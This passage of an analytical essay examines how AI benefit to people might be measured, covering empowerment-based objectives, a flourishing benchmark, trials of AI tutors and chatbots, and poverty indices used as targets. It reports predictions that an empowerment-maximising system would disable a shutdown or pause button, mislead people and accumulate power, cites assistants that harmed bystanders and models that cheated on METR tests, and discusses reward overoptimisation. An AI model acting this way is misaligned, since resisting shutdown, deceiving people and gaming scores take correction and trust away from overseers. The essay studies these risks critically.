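A person who can reach either of two goals with certainty has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, she can reach any one of four goals with probability 1/2. Squaring each probability gives 1/4, so she has log2(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. The squaring is a decision to favour reliable options over uncertain ones.

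To combine scores across people, the system converts each person's power back into an effective number of goals, X = 2^W, and tries to keep the sum of 1/X low. Like the HDI, this formula has implied trade-offs. A small increase in X reduces the sum in proportion to 1/X², so it counts 25 times as much for a person whose X is 2 as for a person whose X is 10.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a closely related set of formulas from general conditions. One condition is that a person's power depends on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, and never on which goals they are. Another treats all people alike, and a third says that adding an all-powerful person to the population makes no difference. The system calculates four things in turn:

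1. C(g), the chance of reaching goal g, which the system discounts so that a goal that takes longer counts for less.
2. Each person's power, I = log2 of Σ_g C(g)^ζ. The paper argues for ζ = 2.
3. The power of everyone at one moment, P = −log2 of Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful.
4. Long-term power, L = −log2 of E[(Σ_t γ^t 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]. Here t is the time from now, γ discounts later moments, η penalises moments when people have little power, ρ penalises uncertainty, and E is the average over possible futures.

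The table applies the third formula to two people, with ξ = 1, and compares it with simply adding up their bits.

| Options of each person | Total bits | P |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 8 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 1 and 1,024 | 10 | −0.001 |

The last case has the highest total in bits, but P ranks it below the case where both people have two options, so no gain to one person can make up for taking away the other's last choice. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this property, which they relate to minimal individual rights.

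The protection is weak when ξ is 1. Suppose three people have two options each. If one drops to a single option, losing her last choice, and the other two go up to five options each, P rises from −0.58 to −0.49, and the system would count this as an improvement. The 2026 paper proves that gains to k other people who start with two options cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect her against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and the system's decisions would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power. Someone has to choose a value of ξ between these extremes, and that value works much like a weight.

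P also falls whenever the population grows. Two people with eight options each give a P of 2, and three such people give 1.42. M0 avoids this because it is an average over the population. The problem does not arise in the model, where the list of people is fixed, but a real-world system would need a rule for how a birth or a death changes the total. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind when the objective covers very many people.

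### What such a system would do

Much of the predicted behaviour sounds like that of a good assistant. The system would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model of imperfect choice in which a person choosing from k options picks the one she intends with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). When β is 2, two options give her 0.63 bits of power, six give 1.09 and twenty give only 0.65.

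The system would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If they make a mistake one time in ten and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 percent, the best policy is to act after one order and one confirmation. By the paper's formula, this raises the discounted chance of the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would do more harm, through delay and further mistakes, than good. The system would also make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

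Other predictions are less reassuring. The system would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. If false beliefs helped people coordinate, it might mislead them about how others will behave. It might also gain more power for itself than it gave to anyone else.

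Heitzig and Potham reply that such things happen only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This reply seems weak because it assumes that the formula measures power well, and a system that deceives people to get a higher score is a reason to doubt that. They do take precautions against errors in the measure. Because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, the system favours better-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They also call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

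So far the experimental evidence is slight. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and its objective counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an assistant can learn a useful sequence of actions from the objective alone. Because the grid held only one person, the experiment could not test any of the rules for aggregating across people.

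### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant that serves only its user affects a bystander. The assistant, user and bystander share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and the user and bystander each try to reach their own targets. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. They count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment over the whole run than it would with an assistant that acts at random.

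One version of each assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment, and the other was trained to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
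| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants were not rewarded for harming anyone. In one layout the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

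Empowerment looks better when the columns are compared. Assistants with few abilities did about equally badly under both objectives, and the differences in the first two rows are within chance. For the more capable assistants, the empowerment objective did much less damage than inferring the user's goal. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that an assistant with a single goal in mind treats the bystander as an obstacle, whereas the empowerment calculation treats the bystander's movements as random, which gives the assistant less reason to interfere. They did not test this separately.

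The percentages depend on how the researchers built the test. Their procedure placed boxes around the user's starting point, which makes conflicts over space more likely than in a random room. The percentages also depend on the choice of baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. If the baseline were having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

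An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's, which Yang and colleagues tried on another 110 layouts. The original objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their targets significantly less often. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Because the joint objective adds the two people's empowerment, measured in bits, a large enough gain to the user could still make up for the bystander losing every choice. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules that out for two people, but nobody seems to have tried it on these layouts.

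### Is counting goals neutral?

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a form of help that makes no assumptions about a person's goal. Heitzig and Potham make a more careful claim, calling their approach "goal-agnostic" but openly describing the parameters in their formulas as normative. Both approaches still require the same decisions as any other measure.

| | London and Heidari | Channel capacity | Heitzig and Potham |
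|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Basic capabilities, and the person's own goals | Later states of the world | Possible goals |
| Weights | None | Depend on which states the model tells apart | Equal for every goal on the list |
| Cutoffs | One for each basic capability, at an unstated level | None | None for people, but each goal is either reached or not |
| Adding people up | Left open | Not part of the definition | A sum that favours those with the least power |

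Weighting every goal equally is still a choice of weights, and the results depend on how the designer divides up the world. Suppose Mina can pick fruit on any of ten identical farms, while Nora can pick fruit or train as a nurse. If the list of goals includes each farm separately, Mina has 3.3 bits of power and Nora has 1. If it includes only occupations, Mina has none and Nora still has 1. Pattanaik and Xu met the same difficulty when they ranked people's freedom by the number of options. An AI system that used the longer list would have more reason to open an eleventh farm than a designer might expect.

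Treating goals even-handedly does not determine which list of goals to use. Suppose events can end in many different ways. One list makes each ending a goal, and another also includes every combination, such as "this ending or that one". Both lists treat all endings equally and meet Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state satisfies at least one goal, but they lead to very different values for having a choice.

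| Change in the endings a person can bring about | Gain if each ending is a goal | Gain if every combination is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| From one to two | 1.00 bits | 0.58 bits |
| From two to ten | 2.32 bits | 0.41 bits |

With the longer list, a person's first real choice matters more than the next eight options combined, but with the shorter list it matters less than half as much. A designer who prefers one of these answers is making a value judgement about freedom and has to defend it as such.

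Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals. That would probably leave out many trivial distinctions between farms. But it would give more places on the list to goals that people often write about, so the weights would partly reflect whose goals appear in the training text. Heitzig and Potham recognise some of this danger, warning that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could produce "wishful thinking". The 2026 paper also mentions an alternative that does not need a separate list of goals, though it would presumably still depend on how the model describes the world.

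Some goals seem to deserve no weight. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which nobody should want to expand. The power formula handles this case fairly well, because helping a hitman reduces the power of the people he might kill. But it doesn't discount options that are merely pointless, so ten indistinguishable ways to waste an afternoon count as much as ten careers if the list includes them.

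Heitzig and Potham have several reasons for accepting these drawbacks. People's goals change, and watching their behaviour can never identify those goals with certainty, so a system that relies on its best guess may confidently pursue the wrong one. A list of basic capabilities is hard to draw up, and applying it requires the system to understand what health or affiliation means in a person's life. Counting reachable states requires less of this understanding. Their system also never settles on one goal, so it has a reason to leave people free to change their minds. Their working hypothesis is that a system with no information about anyone's actual goals can be useful as well as safe.

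These are good reasons to expect fewer errors about what a particular person wants. But the measure still depends on value judgements, which are now made in choosing the list of goals and the parameters, where the people affected are less likely to notice them. Few patients could object to the level of detail in a world model as they could to "bodily health", an item on Nussbaum's list that is written in ordinary words.

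Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle course, in which the system starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it learns what a person wants. This would deal with Mina's farms, but adaptive preferences would again affect the measure. Bea, who cannot ride after dark because men harass her, can choose only between the two of her four possible lives without evening visits. With equal weights on all four, making the streets safe would raise her power by 1 bit. If the system detected that she never goes out in the evening and gave the two lives with evening visits a combined weight of 10 percent, the same change would raise her power by only 0.15 bits.

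## Measuring whether AI has benefited people

Evaluators have to find out whether an AI system leaves people better off, whatever its objective, and their answer depends heavily on what they choose to measure.

### Text, use and life

Suppose Tomas owes money on three credit cards and asks an AI assistant what to do. A researcher who wants to know whether the assistant helped could look at three things:

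- the text, and whether its advice is accurate, clear and kind;
- what Tomas does with it, such as whether he calls his bank or comes back for more advice;
- how his life changes, such as whether he gets out of debt and can afford to see a dentist again.

Development indices try to measure how people's lives turn out. The Human Development Index (HDI), for example, includes life expectancy but not the quality of a country's health leaflets. In the capability approach, good advice is a resource, like a bicycle, and what a person gets from it depends on their circumstances, which the approach calls conversion factors. An AI could give Tomas good advice about his debt and he might still not benefit, because his bank refuses to lower his interest rate or his wages are too irregular for him to keep to a budget.

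The quality of an assistant's text, how much people use it, and how much it improves their lives can easily differ. Suppose 10 percent of users follow one assistant's advice and 40 percent follow another's. The second assistant does more good overall, even if its advice is only half as useful to those who follow it. Companies can record use automatically, but it mostly shows what people prefer, as when programmers accepted more of an assistant's code suggestions. Text is much easier to score than changes in people's lives, which can take months to appear and happen outside what the company observes.

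### How the Flourishing AI Benchmark works

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models that is structured much like a development index. Its seven dimensions are character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

The first five come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He chose things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. He also proposed financial stability, because it helps people keep the other five. Faith is an addition based on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like work or education, rather than one of its main components.

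Gloo, a technology company that directed the research, describes its market as the "faith and flourishing ecosystem" in *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*. Seven of the 13 authors worked at Gloo. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models in the first round, scored 72 out of 100, and would have scored 78 without the faith dimension.

The first edition had 1,229 questions. About seven in ten were questions with one correct answer, such as which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer, and many of these came from existing exams. The rest were requests for advice, such as how to build good credit, and a language model wrote many of them. Hilliard and colleagues admit that the mix mainly reflects which questions were available, much as the indicators in the global poverty index reflect which surveys exist.

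The scoring has four steps:

1. The objective score is the share of exam questions that the model answers correctly.
2. A second language model plays an expert in the dimension and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each piece of advice. A weighted sum of its answers gives a mark from 0 to 100, and the average mark is the subjective score.
3. Judges for the other dimensions also mark the advice if they find it relevant. Their average is the tangential score.
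4. The geometric mean of these three is the dimension's score, and the geometric mean of the seven dimensions is the overall score.

All four steps concern text. Five of the judge's 25 questions are about effects on the user, such as whether the advice would plausibly improve health, and they carry about 17 percent of the positive weight. About 40 percent is for referring to the dimension's principles and agreeing with them. The positive weights add up to 30.25, but the formula divides by 32.5. Unless the published list contains a misprint, perfect advice would score 93, just above the benchmark's target of 90.

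An answer's score can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) reports that a detailed answer about treatments for chronic foot pain scored 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources. Citations are worth only 1.5 points under the original weights, so the answer must have lost most of its marks for other reasons. Nobody checked whether it would help a person with foot pain to walk. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the advice helps people flourish would take a study that follows them over time.

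### What a point of faith is worth

The method used for the HDI also gives the trade-offs in this benchmark. Because all seven dimensions count equally, the result is simple:

value of a point of faith = finances score / faith score

The scores for o3 were as follows.

| Dimension | Objective | Subjective | Tangential | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 94 | 89 | 80 | 88 |
| Faith | 74 | 43 | 25 | 43 |

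For o3, gaining one point in faith makes up for losing about two points in finances (88/43), whereas an ordinary average would trade them one for one. The three parts of each dimension also count equally, so the same calculation applies to them. Few users would guess from the overall score that one point for the religious content of answers on other subjects makes up for losing nearly four points of accuracy on financial questions (94/25).

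Trade-offs in the HDI involve years and dollars, which have a meaning outside the index, but two of the three parts of a faith score are just points that judges award. If the judges doubled both parts for every model, o3's faith score would rise from 43 to about 68, and a point of faith would be worth about 1.3 points of finances instead of two, even though no model's answers had changed. The ranking of models would stay the same, because overall scores are geometric means and would all rise by the same factor.

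Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not mask weakness in another. With 21 component scores, however, a large drop in one still has little effect on the overall score. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) records that GPT-5.1's accuracy on the exam questions about character fell from 83 to 37 percent between December 2025 and June 2026. By the formula, that drop alone would lower the overall score from 83 to about 80. The actual overall score fell to 79.

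### Better models or a different test?

After the first round, a panel of experts reviewed the questions, and Gloo cut them to 807 and increased the share that ask for advice. Average scores rose from 60 in July 2025 to 78 in December. Gloo attributed the increase to steady progress in the models, but five models appear under the same name in both rounds.

| Model | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
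| o3 | 72 | 84 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 68 |

The two Llama models are fixed files that anyone can download, so their gains of 12 to 15 points must come from the new test or from how Gloo ran them. This suggests that most of the 18-point rise in the average has the same cause. The HDI had a similar problem when UNDP changed its formula and countries moved between categories without any change in people's lives.

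The June 2026 round covered 36 models. The best scored 83 or 84, and none reached the target of 90. Gloo used the same questions and the same judges, two OpenAI models, as before, but cannot rule out that the judges had changed. The faith judge rated 39 percent of one model's answers on other subjects as relevant to faith, up from 24 percent in December, and Gloo does not know why. Having a human panel mark a sample of the same answers in each round would help show whether the judges had changed.

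### One score for many kinds of life

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores depend on an idea of the good life. They kept the questions and the formula but gave the judges a Christian perspective and adapted the marking criteria to it. Across 20 models, the average score fell from 78 to 61. The faith score fell by 31 points and the health score by only 5.

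One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. An answer that recommended journaling and therapy scored well under the general criteria but badly under the Christian ones, where it was marked down for treating forgiveness as a way of coping. An answer that cited Scripture and suggested prayer scored well under the Christian criteria. Either answer could be better, depending on who asked. Skytland and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with a chosen perspective, not a model's overall quality.

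Gloo has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it offers models tuned on Christian material, which unsurprisingly score about 30 points higher than ordinary models on the Christian version. This is a reason for someone other than Gloo to check the judges, although it doesn't show that they are wrong. The published trend needs checking too. GPT-5.2 scored 17 points lower on the Christian version than on the general one in December, but only 4 points lower in June. Gloo attributes the smaller average gap mainly to newly added models and lists GPT-5.2 among them, although the December results already included it.

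*Positive Alignment* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that the trade-offs between the parts of a good life vary with culture, social position and stage of life. Children may need different things from adults to flourish, and people's needs may differ between scarcity and abundance.

If that is right, a fixed score can rank assistants wrongly for a large share of their users. Suppose one assistant scores 90 on finances and 70 on relationships, and another scores 75 and 85. Using a geometric mean with equal weights, the second is slightly ahead, at 79.8 to 79.4. Someone who is about to lose their home might reasonably put 80 percent of the weight on finances, and the first would then lead by 86 to 77. The same person might prefer the second assistant ten years later.

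A fixed score can still be useful for basic needs. People disagree less about the worst life than about the best, and few would object to counting hunger or untreated illness against an assistant that caused them. A fixed score for meaning or happiness is harder to defend. Beyond basic needs, *Positive Alignment* would let users and communities decide what a system should help them become. This respects their differences but makes it harder to compare people. It also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because a person who expects little may set goals that are easy to reach.

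*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) allows experts to add, merge and revise its dimensions as evidence accumulates. That suits a changing subject, but scores from different years will be comparable only if someone also runs the old version on the new models. Despite its name, the benchmark measures model behavior that experts connect with flourishing, so it doesn't directly measure how people's lives go either.

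### Compared with what?

Even a perfect measure of people's lives would not show whether AI had improved them. An index describes a condition, while a claim of benefit compares two:

benefit = outcome with the AI − outcome without it

Nobody can observe how the same person fares both with and without an AI assistant over the same period. Suppose a thousand people start using an assistant, and their average life satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.4 in a year. If similar people without the assistant rose from 6.0 to 6.3, the assistant probably accounts for only 0.1 of the gain. This comparison could still mislead, because people who sign up may have already decided to change their lives. Randomly choosing who gets the assistant removes that difference, apart from chance variation.

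In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a measure called "Return on Flourishing". It would weigh an AI system's contribution, compared with what would have happened otherwise, against its resources, risks and opportunity costs. Opportunity costs matter because the alternative to the AI could be a good teacher, a search engine or nothing at all. An AI tutor might help a student who has no teacher but harm a student who would otherwise have asked a good teacher.

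A trial can randomise access to the assistant and let people decide whether to use it. If 40 percent of those offered it use it, and the average gain among everyone offered it is 2 points, the average gain per user is 5 points, provided the offer does nothing for the others. A trial that records only functionings would miss any value the offer has for people who decline it.

### Two trials that measured people

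Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), tested AI tutors on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, using their usual materials, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or a version that gave hints but not answers. They then sat an exam without help.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
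|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Version that gave hints | 127% better | No significant difference |

A study that measured only performance on the practice problems would have found a large benefit from both versions. The exam, which comes closer to measuring what students could do for themselves, showed harm from the ordinary version and no clear benefit from the other. Students who used the ordinary version did not think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the harm.

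The trial covered one school, an older model and a few hours of teaching. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial cannot show how much students forget or catch up over a year. Still, it shows that students can perform better with a tool but have lower ability without it. Whether the lower ability matters depends partly on whether the students will always have the tool.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) measured loneliness, among other outcomes, in 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, though they tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally.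 Voice seemed to have some advantage over text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. Since they chose how long to use it, the trial cannot show whether heavy use made them lonely or loneliness led to heavy use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether having one is better than having none. Even if average loneliness had halved over the four weeks, the cause might have been the time of year or the researchers' attention.

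Small effects are also hard to detect. Each of the three text and voice groups had about 327 people, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations about three times in four. More than a billion people use AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment*, so a difference too small for this trial to detect could still add up to a lot of loneliness.

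### What UNDP asked people about AI

UNDP's Human Development Report *A matter of choice* (2025) calls for new benchmarks that measure AI's potential to advance human development. UNDP wants these to supplement existing benchmarks and to steer developers towards products that are both useful to society and profitable. The report's overview does not specify dimensions, weights or a formula for the new benchmarks.

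Between November 2024 and January 2025, UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, mostly by random telephone calls. The countries hold 63 percent of the world's population. About a fifth of respondents already used AI. In countries below the "very high" HDI group, about two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. Among all respondents, 61 percent expected AI to enhance their work and 51 percent expected it to automate some of that work.

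These figures on use and expectations help with planning, but they don't measure whether anyone learned more, became healthier or found better work. The survey questions that came closest to measuring capability were about how much control people have over their lives now, and how much they expect to have in five years as AI becomes part of daily life. UNDP reports the difference between the two answers as the expected effect of AI on people's agency, and finds that older people expect to lose more control than younger people do.

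A simpler explanation may be age, since a person of 75 might expect to have less control at 80 even if nobody had invented AI. UNDP could separate expectations about aging from expectations about AI by asking half of each age group about the next five years without mentioning AI. To learn what AI had done, it would have to survey the same people again in 2030 and compare those who had gained access to AI with similar people who had not.

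## What changes when a measure becomes a target

UNDP's survey only records what people report, but many governments promise to move a measure by a stated amount. According to Alkire and Selden, 56 developing countries had their own official poverty indices by April 2026, and Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico have tied plans or budgets to theirs. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, predicts that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it was meant to measure.

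### Colombia's traffic lights

Colombia launched its index in 2011, with 15 indicators. In its National Development Plan, the government set targets for particular sectors and aimed to reduce the headcount from 30.4 percent in 2010 to 22.5 percent in 2014, according to MPPN, a network of governments that use such indices.

*National Roundtable and Dashboard for Poverty Reduction in Colombia* (Zavaleta and Angulo, 2017) describes how the president followed up these targets. He chaired a committee that ministers had to attend, and a dashboard showed a red, yellow or green light for each indicator. A green light required only a quarter of the planned progress. The main survey came out once a year, so officials estimated quarterly progress from administrative records, such as the number of people newly enrolled in public health insurance.

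The committee's best-documented success was in housing. The government had promised a million homes, 420,000 of them for people in extreme poverty, and the housing ministry planned large projects in big cities. When officials compared the plans with poverty maps, they saw that most households in extreme poverty were in the countryside. After a dispute between the housing, planning and finance departments, the government changed its programmes to improve the index, which in this case also meant directing them at the people who needed houses.

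Health insurance seems a more likely place to find distortion. The plan was to cut the share of people without it from 24.2 percent in 2008 to 0.5 percent, while no other indicator was supposed to fall by more than 7.3 points. Enrolling people is mostly administrative work, and someone with an insurance card may still be unable to see a doctor. But between 2008 and 2012 the share without insurance and the share without access to health services both fell by about 26 percent, so at least until 2012, the growth in coverage seems to have come with better access to care.

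It is less clear that the targets made the headcount fall faster. It fell by 4.3 points between 2008 and 2010, before the index existed, and by 3.4 points between 2010 and 2012.

At first the planning department designed the index, helped set the goals and explained any shortfall to the committee. Since 2012 the national statistics office, DANE, has estimated and published the results, according to its *Pobreza multidimensional en Colombia 2023* (2024). Zavaleta and Angulo worried that the committee depended on the will of the president. The index may also be becoming less useful as a target. Colombia One's *Colombia Recorded 5.2 Million People Living in Multidimensional Poverty in 2025* reports that a redesign is under review because several dimensions have reached very low levels and are barely changing.

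### Costa Rica's budget

In March 2016 Costa Rica's cabinet asked social agencies to use the national index when allocating money, including to programmes "with the largest impact on reducing the index". The pilot that followed covered ten programmes in seven institutions (Conconi, Hernández-Licona and Pinilla-Roncancio, 2025, *Budget Allocation using National Multidimensional Poverty Indices*). The government chose the programmes for how directly they were likely to affect the index.

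*The MPI as a Tool for Achieving Poverty Reduction Goals* (Fernández Arauz, 2019) explains how analysts predicted the effect of the benefits planned for 2017. In the household survey data, they removed deprivations from some poor households to match those benefits, then recalculated the poverty rate. After repeating this 10,000 times, they expected the share of households in poverty to fall from 20.5 percent to about 18.5 percent.

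The simulation assumed that every new benefit would reach a household that was poor by the index, although most agencies had been selecting people by income. It also recalculated only the headcount, not intensity, so a benefit that helped a very deprived household but did not lift it out of poverty added nothing to the predicted result.

Between 2014 and 2018 the poverty rate fell from 21.7 to 18.8 percent, and Conconi and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the new budgeting. They work at OPHI, which promotes the method, and they have no comparison group. If Fernández Arauz's figure for 2016 is comparable, about 40 percent of the fall came before the first budget based on the index. Income poverty also fell, from 22.4 to 20.0 percent, which makes it less likely that agencies merely found ways to move the index, but a growing economy could have lowered both rates.

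### Mexico's evaluation council

Mexico counts people as poor if their income is below a set line and they have at least one deprivation in education, health care, social security, housing or food. Until 2025 an independent council, CONEVAL, produced the poverty figures and evaluated social programmes. Each year it ranked the programmes by how much they could reduce poverty on the official measure. From 2015 the government used this ranking in its budget decisions, though Conconi and colleagues found no public record of how it made them.

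Crónica's *Medición oficial de pobreza* (2026) argues that this strategy attacked the indicators rather than poverty itself, and likens it to a central bank fighting inflation by fixing the prices of the goods in the official basket. The comparison explains the danger well, but families who got a solid floor or a water connection were better off whatever the government's motive.

Infobae's *Día Internacional de la Erradicación de la Pobreza* (2026) gives figures for the following years that show more clearly what a headcount can hide.

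| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People in poverty | 43.2% | 29.6% |
| People without access to health services | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Average number of deprivations among the poor | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A person whose wages rise above the income line is no longer counted as poor, even if she loses her health care in the same year. Mexico counts six possible deprivations. Multiplying the share of people in poverty (the headcount) by the average share of these deprivations that poor people have gives 0.158 for 2016 and 0.123 for 2024, a fall of 22 percent. The headcount alone fell by 31 percent. The average rose among the poor, but this does not prove that those who stayed poor became worse off, because people with few deprivations may have left poverty first.

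The Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia notes in *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025) that the 2024 survey changed its questions about health services, and asks the national statistics institute, INEGI, to explain how this affected the health figure. But INEGI's series had already reached 28.2 percent in 2020, so the new questions cannot explain most of the increase.

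Mexico used to have a second official body, CONEVAL, that could challenge INEGI over such changes. In 2016 INEGI changed how it measured household income, and the income of the poorest households appeared to rise by 33.6 percent in a year. CONEVAL publicly rejected the result and complained that INEGI had neither consulted it nor documented the new method (El Universal, 2016).

Congress abolished CONEVAL in a reform passed in November 2024, and INEGI took over its work on 17 July 2025, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2025). A January 2026 law also lets INEGI set the criteria for measuring poverty. INEGI is legally autonomous and kept CONEVAL's method for the 2024 figures, and the Consorcio praised its professionalism. But INEGI, which CONEVAL corrected in 2016, now runs the survey, sets the method and publishes the result. A unit of the finance ministry will evaluate individual programmes,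 according to Expansión's *Inegi quita la lupa de los programas sociales* (2026), so the ministry that allocates the money will also judge how well it was spent.

A government can also choose which measure to talk about. ABC Color's *México celebra reducción de pobreza estimada por Banco Mundial* (2026) describes a November press conference where officials presented World Bank figures for income poverty, which fell from 35.3 percent in 2018 to a projected 20 percent in 2026. Those figures do not cover health care.

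### An optimiser and four people

Ministers have to answer to courts, newspapers and voters as well as meet a target. An optimiser, a program that always takes whichever action most improves a score, responds only to the target, so its choices show what the target rewards by itself. Suppose an optimiser is deciding how to help the four people from the earlier example. Of the four possible deprivations, Carlos has none, Dina has one, Emil has two and Farah has three. A person with two or more counts as poor.

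The optimiser can remove one deprivation. The table shows how much each choice would lower the headcount, the adjusted headcount ratio M0, and a third measure, the average of everyone's squared deprivation score with no poverty cutoff.

| Person helped | Headcount | M0 | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina (score 1/4) | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Emil (1/2) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| Farah (3/4) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.078 |

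If the optimiser is rewarded for reducing the headcount, it gets nothing for removing one deprivation from Farah, who is worst off. If it is rewarded for reducing M0, it gets something, but only half as much as for removing one from Emil, whose score is right at the cutoff. With three removals, it can bring both measures to zero by taking one deprivation from Emil and two from Farah. Three people would still lack something, but helping them further would earn no more reward.

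The results are worse if the optimiser can also take things away. Suppose it moves Farah's electricity supply to Emil's house, which has none. Farah now lacks everything, while Emil has one deprivation left and no longer counts as poor. The headcount falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and M0 falls from 0.3125 to 0.25, so both measures improve even though the poorest person in the group has lost her electricity. The squared score rises from 0.219 to 0.281, correctly showing a loss.

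The global poverty index has similar shortcuts. A family with all six standard-of-living deprivations and no others scores exactly one third, the cutoff for being counted as poor. If the family owns a phone but nothing else on the list of assets, giving it a radio lowers its score below the cutoff, and no one in the household is counted as poor any more.

A poverty cutoff helps readers of statistics see how many people are poor. In a reward, the same cutoff determines which people an optimiser is rewarded for helping. M0's simple breakdown by indicator also helps readers but is of little use to an optimiser. A designer who needs a reward should probably drop the poverty cutoff and give more weight to people with many deprivations. That would correct the order in which the optimiser helps these four people, but it would not address deprivations that the index leaves out.

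### The argument against a capability reward

The missing deprivations are the starting point for a more general argument against training an AI system directly on capability indicators:

1. The indicators are proxies for what people are able to do and be.
2. An AI system in training searches for high scores harder and faster than a ministry does.
3. The harder the search, the more of the gain comes from cases where the proxy and the aim come apart.
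4. So an indicator that works tolerably as a government target could fail badly as a training reward.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since most official indicators record functionings or resources rather than opportunities. Training would add a second approximation, because a developer cannot wait a year for a household survey each time the system tries something. The reward would have to come from a quick estimate of the indicator, much as Colombia used enrolment records between surveys.

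On the second premise, Colombia's committee met a few times a year, while a training run can score thousands of attempts in a day. Recent AI models also find shortcuts that their testers did not intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. The tests covered technical work, not anyone's welfare, but they show how much a score can depend on whether shortcuts count.

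The best-known evidence for the third premise is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which Heitzig and Potham cite when they warn about over-optimisation. Gao and his colleagues used one reward model as the "gold" standard, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the imitations. When they did this by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest imitation score, the gold score roughly followed

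gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the original model would have written, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the imitation score keeps improving. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain in the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and disappears when d reaches 10. The gold score declined less with larger reward models. Because the gold score also came from a model, the experiment compares two scores and does not test how either relates to people's lives.

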